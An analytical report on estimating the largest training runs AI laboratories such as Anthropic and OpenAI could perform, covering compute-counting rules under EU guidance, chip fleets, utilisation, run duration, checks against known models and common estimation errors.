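Denain and Wu include reinforcement learning in the cost of a final run. They assume 5% to 20% utilisation for it, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. They treat synthetic data as a separate research cost.

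The European Union's rule counts more compute. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a threshold Llama 3 405B had already passed. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even data they discard. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively.

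The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, and training on one takes six. If the samples are of equal length, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, so the total under the rule is 4.3 times the training compute alone.

| Type of compute | Weight updates only | Denain and Wu | EU cumulative rule |
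|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Generated attempts | Do not count | Count | Count, on the natural reading |
| Private synthetic data | Does not count | Separate research cost | Counts |
| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Separate research cost | Need not count |
| Experiments that only teach the staff | Do not count | Separate research cost | Need not count |

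The first column is also the Commission's definition for models below the systemic-risk level. The Commission's cumulative rule excludes evaluations, training separate reward models, and training a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 H100e at its main site and 200,000 at other sites. It pretrains for 60 days at the main site, at 35% utilisation, and then does 30 days of reinforcement learning. If generating attempts takes 4.5 times as many FLOP as the updates, as in INTELLECT-2, and runs at 15% utilisation, each updating chip needs about ten generating chips.

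| Training compute (FLOP) | Main site only | With the other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.79 × 10^26 | 1.79 × 10^26 |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | 0.08 × 10^26 | 0.23 × 10^26 |
| Generated attempts | 0.35 × 10^26 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| **Total, weight updates only** | 1.87 × 10^26 | 2.03 × 10^26 |
| **Total, with attempts** | 2.22 × 10^26 | 3.08 × 10^26 |

The other sites raise the total by 39% if attempts count toward it and by 8% if they don't. An estimate of the maximum wouldn't include even the 8%, because the laboratory could perform more weight-update FLOP by pretraining at the main site for all 90 days. If it spent all 90 days on reinforcement learning instead, the other sites would triple the total.

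The difference can also affect who is legally responsible for a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 10^25. Reinforcement learning that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP for updates and 9 × 10^24 for attempts would exceed the limit only if the attempts counted.

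An estimate of a laboratory's largest run should therefore give two compute figures, one for weight updates alone and one that also includes generating text. The smaller figure is the one to compare with cluster size. The larger figure doesn't imply a proportionally better model, since a FLOP spent generating text may improve a model more or less than a FLOP of pretraining.

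## Estimating a laboratory's largest possible run

At the end of 2025, Anthropic could have started a training run of about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP on its largest cluster or, on paper, 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP on its whole fleet. The two figures come from the same formula and differ only in the chip count. A useful estimate therefore gives four figures, one for each way of counting the chips.

| Figure | Chips counted | Question |
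|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | The chips a laboratory can use at its biggest site | How large a run could it do with ordinary synchronous training? |
| Joined sites | The largest cluster, plus other sites that a fast link joins or could join | How much larger could the run be if the laboratory trained across sites? |
| Research compute | Every chip that isn't serving users, wherever it is | How much compute could go into one model, including generated text, without turning customers away? |
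| Whole fleet | Every chip the laboratory rents | What total could no run exceed? |

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a single campus could support a training run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and a network of sites could support a much larger one, of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the date on which the run starts, and count only chips that are running by then.
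2. Take the largest site, and remove other tenants' chips and any spares.
3. Add sites with the same type of chip, if a fast link between them exists or one provider could plausibly build it.
4. Multiply the fleet by the share that goes to research.
5. Take the whole fleet as the ceiling.
6. Multiply each chip count by 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP, which is the work one H100e does in 100 days.
7. Check that the laboratory's users would fit on the chips the run leaves free.

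The multiplier in step six comes from 989 teraFLOP per second, 35% utilisation and 8.64 million seconds:

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP.

### Speed, utilisation and duration

These figures use the H100's 16-bit speed, and using its 8-bit speed would double them. The higher figures are not impossible, since some laboratories do much of their training in 8-bit arithmetic. But 8-bit jobs usually reach a smaller share of the higher speed, because memory and networks do not also become twice as fast.

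The multiplier is too low for chips with no 8-bit mode. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the H100e conversion uses these chips' 16-bit speed instead. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits would count as only half an H100e, and multiplying by 989 would give half its actual 16-bit speed. This matters little for fleets of recent chips.

Large runs usually achieve 30% to 50% utilisation while the job is running. Reducing this by a tenth for downtime gives 27% to 45%. The middle of that range, about 35%, applies to pretraining. Generating text uses chips less efficiently, so the research figure needs a correction.

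Run duration is the assumption a laboratory can change most easily. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models and found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimated how long a run can get before it stops making economic sense. Because methods and chips keep improving, a laboratory that starts a very long run would have a better model on the same date if it waited and trained for a shorter time with newer ones.

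A simple version of the argument gives the limit. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and lasts *T* years, and that methods and hardware together improve at a continuous rate *r*. The value of the run is proportional to

*T × e^(−rT)*

because a longer run does more work but starts with older technology. This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3 times a year and hardware price-performance at 1.35 times a year, so *r* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's own middle estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

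The limit is shorter if a laboratory cannot add chips during a run, because a laboratory that waits to start then also gets a larger cluster. The largest AI data center has grown by 3.3 times a year since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Using that rate in place of the hardware trend gives a limit of 5.2 months. Epoch AI prefers the longer limit because it thinks developers can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort.

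If the current trend continues, run lengths will reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Because the trend is growth of 1.4 times a year, this implies a run length of about 5.3 months, or 160 days, at the end of 2025.

A 100-day run is therefore short for a maximum, but it is a convenient standard because it is close to the length of GPT-4's run and easy to scale. A 160-day run performs 1.6 times as much computation, and an 8.6-month run performs 2.6 times as much. In 8.6 months, New Carlisle alone would perform about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than Anthropic's whole fleet would in 100 days.

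### Anthropic at the end of 2025

Suppose the run starts on 1 January 2026 and ends in the second week of April. New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100e on the starting date, so the largest-cluster figure is

470,000 × 3.0 × 10^21 ≈ 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

Amazon has not disclosed how many spare chips it keeps there. If it kept one chip in nine spare, as Meta does at Prometheus, the figure would be 1.25 × 10^27. The site had grown to 686,000 H100e by 23 March. If Anthropic had added the new chips to the run as soon as they appeared, the total would have been about 9% higher.

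The best candidate for a joined site is Amazon's campus in Madison County, Mississippi, roughly 1,050 km away, which had about 210,000 H100e. It has the same owner and probably the same type of chip. Together the two campuses had about 680,000 H100e, which gives a run of 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP. If Anthropic could use little of the Mississippi campus, the total would be closer to 1.5 × 10^27. The distance would not prevent a synchronous run, but nobody has shown publicly that Amazon has the hundred or more terabits per second of bandwidth that a very large model would need.

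Anthropic's research compute was between 610,000 and 790,000 H100e, depending on which share of spending the analyst uses. The midpoint of 700,000 gives 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. This applies pretraining utilisation to every chip, which is too high if the scattered chips are generating text. If New Carlisle pretrained at 35% utilisation and the other 230,000 H100e generated text at 15%, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

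The two campuses together had almost as many chips as Anthropic's research share, so a run across both would have stopped nearly all its experiments or taken chips from its customers.

A training run on the whole fleet of 1.19 million H100e could use at most 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Excluding the roughly 120,000 H100e that cloud companies used to serve Claude lowers the maximum to 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

A training run that filled New Carlisle would leave Anthropic 720,000 H100e elsewhere, enough to serve its users. Serving them took at most 34% to 48% of Anthropic's compute spending, or about 400,000 to 570,000 H100e, so 150,000 to 320,000 would remain for experiments.

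Each of these results is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. For sites that have held the size record, as New Carlisle did in December 2025, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time. The utilisation range of 27% to 45% is also about a factor of 1.3 either side of 35%. Multiplying the two gives 1.7, but both estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. Independent errors of this kind combine through their logarithms:

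√(0.26² + 0.26²) ≈ 0.37, and e^0.37 ≈ 1.45.

The interval for the fleet, 842,000 to 1.72 million H100e, leads to almost the same factor.

| Figure | Chips (H100e) | 100-day run (FLOP) | Plausible range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | 470,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 0.9–2.1 × 10^27 |
| Joined sites | 680,000 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 1.4–3.1 × 10^27 |
| Research compute | 700,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 1.4–3.1 × 10^27 |
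| Whole fleet | 1,190,000 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.4–5.3 × 10^27 |

The range for joined sites covers errors in chip counts and utilisation, but not the possibility that the sites lack an adequate link. If they lack one, the largest-cluster figure applies.

### OpenAI at the end of 2025

OpenAI had a larger fleet than Anthropic, but its largest possible run on one site was probably smaller. The table's low count for OpenAI's largest cluster is for Abilene, which OpenAI had to itself, and the high count is for all of Fairwater Atlanta, which it shared with Microsoft.

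| Figure | Chips (H100e) | 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | 250,000 to 370,000 | 0.75–1.1 × 10^27 |
| Joined sites | 440,000 to 730,000 | 1.3–2.2 × 10^27 |
| Research compute | 870,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| Whole fleet | 1,740,000 | 5.2 × 10^27 |

The joined sites are Microsoft's campuses at Atlanta and Goodyear and its Project Osmium site. In the high count, OpenAI has all three, and in the low count it has all of Osmium and half of the other two. Microsoft says its dedicated network reaches older clusters as well as the Fairwater sites, but it hasn't named the older ones, so including Goodyear and Osmium is a guess. The count excludes Abilene because nobody has announced a link between it and Microsoft's sites.

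OpenAI's fleet was 4.7 to 7 times the size of its largest cluster, while Anthropic's was 2.5 times. Estimating each laboratory's largest cluster as a fixed percentage of its fleet would have ranked OpenAI above Anthropic, even though OpenAI's largest cluster was smaller.

### Both laboratories in late 2026

Counts for late 2026 are fairly good for individual sites but not for whole fleets. The Anthropic sites analysts can identify hold about 2 million H100e, while outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year would mean 4.3 to 5.2 million at the efficiency of its 2025 fleet. The table uses 2 to 5 million and applies the 66% research share from the first half of the year. For OpenAI, it uses the 5.2 million H100e Epoch AI expected the company to exceed and assumes that research still gets half.

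| Figure | Anthropic (H100e) | Anthropic, 100 days (FLOP) | OpenAI (H100e) | OpenAI, 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | 818,000 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 1,019,000 | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| Joined sites | 1.2–1.5 million | 3.6–4.5 × 10^27 | Up to 1.2 million | Up to 3.6 × 10^27 |
| Research compute | 1.3–3.3 million | 4–10 × 10^27 | 2.6 million | 8 × 10^27 |
| Whole fleet | 2–5 million | 6–15 × 10^27 | 5.2 million | 16 × 10^27 |

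Anthropic's largest cluster is again New Carlisle. Using the 686,000 H100e that Epoch AI dates to March, rather than its October extrapolation, lowers the figure to 2.1 × 10^27. Anthropic's joined sites are New Carlisle and Amazon's two Mississippi campuses, assuming all three use compatible chips. The low count uses Madison County's June capacity, and the high count uses its September forecast.

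OpenAI's largest cluster is now Abilene. It also has capacity at two Fairwater campuses, which Microsoft has already linked and which together hold about 1.2 million H100e. A run across both campuses would be larger than one at Abilene only if OpenAI had more than 84% of their combined capacity. With half, it would have about 610,000 H100e, which is less than it has at Abilene.

Over the past few years, the largest site has grown by 3.3 times a year and training time by 1.4 times, which together would make the largest run grow by 4.6 times a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the same figure for the largest run, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives roughly 5. These trends cover different periods, so the exact match is partly luck. Epoch AI expects no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Until then, runs can outgrow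 what Colossus 2 allows only if they last longer, use it more efficiently or span several sites.

### Testing the method on known runs

Three models have enough public information about their hardware for a test. For GPT-4, the hardware figures come from a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives them as about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is rated at 312 teraFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so over 95 days at 35% utilisation,

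25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 8.2 × 10^6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI's published estimate is 2.1 × 10^25, which implies a utilisation of 33%. The agreement is limited evidence, because Epoch AI also worked from the hardware and the length of the run. It shows that the arithmetic and the utilisation are reasonable, but both results would be wrong if the leak was wrong.

| Model | Reported or estimated hardware | Result at 35% utilisation (FLOP) | Published estimates (FLOP) |
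|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25,000 A100s, 90–100 days | 2.1–2.4 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100s, 90–165 days | 1.1–4.9 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^25; about 2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 246 million H100-hours | 3.1 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |

The published estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of three. Epoch AI's 6.4 × 10^25 is a low-precision figure that it appears to have inferred from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested that technique on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The larger estimate follows from the claim in tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. The hardware result supports the larger estimate, because even the smallest and shortest version of the run would exceed 6.4 × 10^25 unless utilisation were 21% or lower.

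Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the worst match. Epoch AI estimated that its training took 246 million H100-hours, or about 51 days on 200,000 chips. At full 16-bit speed those hours would give 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimated total of 5 × 10^26 implies 57% utilisation, which is higher than large runs normally reach. The same total would be 29% of what the chips could do at full 8-bit speed, which is ordinary. xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the run, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. Epoch AI warns that both rest largely on vague public statements from xAI. Transformer notes that some people credited xAI with a run of 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10^26.

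The method comes within about 10% of the GPT-4 estimate and within a factor of two of the other two, except for the GPT-4.5 figure inferred from benchmarks. Llama 3 405B can't be used to test the method, because the 35% utilisation figure comes mainly from its record.

### Why real runs are smaller

Laboratories have rarely used more than half of their fleets for one run. The table divides published estimates of each run's training compute by the compute the laboratory's whole fleet could have supplied in 100 days, around the time training probably started.

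| Model | Fleet at the time (H100e) | Whole fleet, 100 days (FLOP) | Estimated run (FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | About 200,000 | 6.0 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | About a third |
| Claude Opus 4 | 209,000 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 24% |
| Grok 4 | 203,000 | 6.1 × 10^26 | 3.1–5 × 10^26 | 51–82% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 248,000 | 7.4 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 7% |

The starting dates are guesses. The fleet figures are for year-end 2024, except GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI calls its Opus 4 estimate speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The Behemoth estimate dates from when Meta was still training the model. Grok 4 has the highest share partly because xAI had nearly all its chips at one site and, at the time, few customers to serve.

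GPT-5 is the clearest case of a laboratory choosing a smaller run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final run was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's, though it gives no FLOP figure. OpenAI's fleet roughly tripled between mid-2024 and spring 2025, so a lack of chips can't fully explain the smaller run.

The main reason was that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later phase that includes reinforcement learning. New reasoning techniques then improved post-training so much that a model could match an older one with about a tenth of the pretraining. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model with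 $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would perform as well. The real saving varied with the task, and Epoch AI's data were limited.

OpenAI could have spent the compute it saved on pre-training GPT-5 on a much longer post-training phase, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time and the data. Scaling up post-training requires high-quality tasks for the model to practise on and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on large models. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve. OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller.

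Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. It predicted that GPT-6, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

A large run also takes chips away from other work. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. In practice, the run would have tied up about half the company's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them for users and experiments.

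The assumptions used here make that run look even more demanding. In 90 days at 35% utilisation, 10^27 FLOP takes about 370,000 H100e. Finishing in the same time with 200,000 would require sustaining 65% of their 16-bit speed, or 33% of their 8-bit speed. Epoch AI has since estimated OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 at 384,000 H100e, so the run could have needed almost all of it.

By the end of 2025 that objection had weakened. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 330,000 H100e, fewer than New Carlisle or Fairwater Atlanta had, and less than a third of either laboratory's fleet. Even so, You expected no pretraining run of that size until 2027. Large runs are also risky. OpenAI reportedly considered GPT-4.5 a disappointment, and Transformer reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models from competitors. Laboratories therefore want to test a training recipe at small scale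 before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

### Common errors

Most of the common errors make the estimate too high.

| Error | Direction | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a facility's total power as the power of its computing equipment | Too high | 10% to 70% |
| Counting announced buildings as running | Too high | Double, for New Carlisle's 2028 plan against October 2026 |
| Giving a shared site to one tenant | Too high | About 40% for SpaceXAI at Colossus 2 |
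| Applying a year-end fleet to a run that began earlier | Too high | About 50% for OpenAI in 2025 |
| Multiplying H100e by the 8-bit speed | Too high | Double |
| Counting spare chips as working chips | Too high | About 12% if one chip in nine is a spare |
| Subtracting downtime from a utilisation figure that already includes it | Too low | About 10% |
| Ignoring chips that join during the run | Too low | About 9% for New Carlisle in early 2026 |

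The power error can make the estimate too high or too low. If an analyst assumes that a company's figure covers cooling when it covers only the computing equipment, the estimate will be too low.

Colossus 2 held about 1.48 million H100e at the end of November 2026, but SpaceX rents some of that capacity to Google, Anthropic and the startup Reflection AI. Google's deal works out at about $3,300 per H100e per month. At the same rate, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would cover all of Colossus 1 and about 100,000 H100e at Colossus 2, and Reflection's $150 million would cover about 45,000. Together with Google's 280,000, these rentals would leave roughly 1.05 million H100e at Colossus 2 for SpaceXAI and Cursor. A 100-day run on those would perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP, compared with 4.4 × 10^27 on the whole site.

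The year-end error arises because the fleets grow quickly. OpenAI's grew 4.5 times during 2025. If growth was steady, it had about 1.15 million H100e 100 days before the end of the year, against 1.74 million at year-end. For a 100-day run ending at year-end, using the December fleet would overstate the run's compute by 51% if it kept its original chips, and by about 22% if it added new ones as they arrived.

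Errors in the same direction multiply. An analyst who counted OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 and used the chips' 8-bit speed would estimate a 100-day run at about 10^28 FLOP, around 14 times what OpenAI could have done at Abilene.
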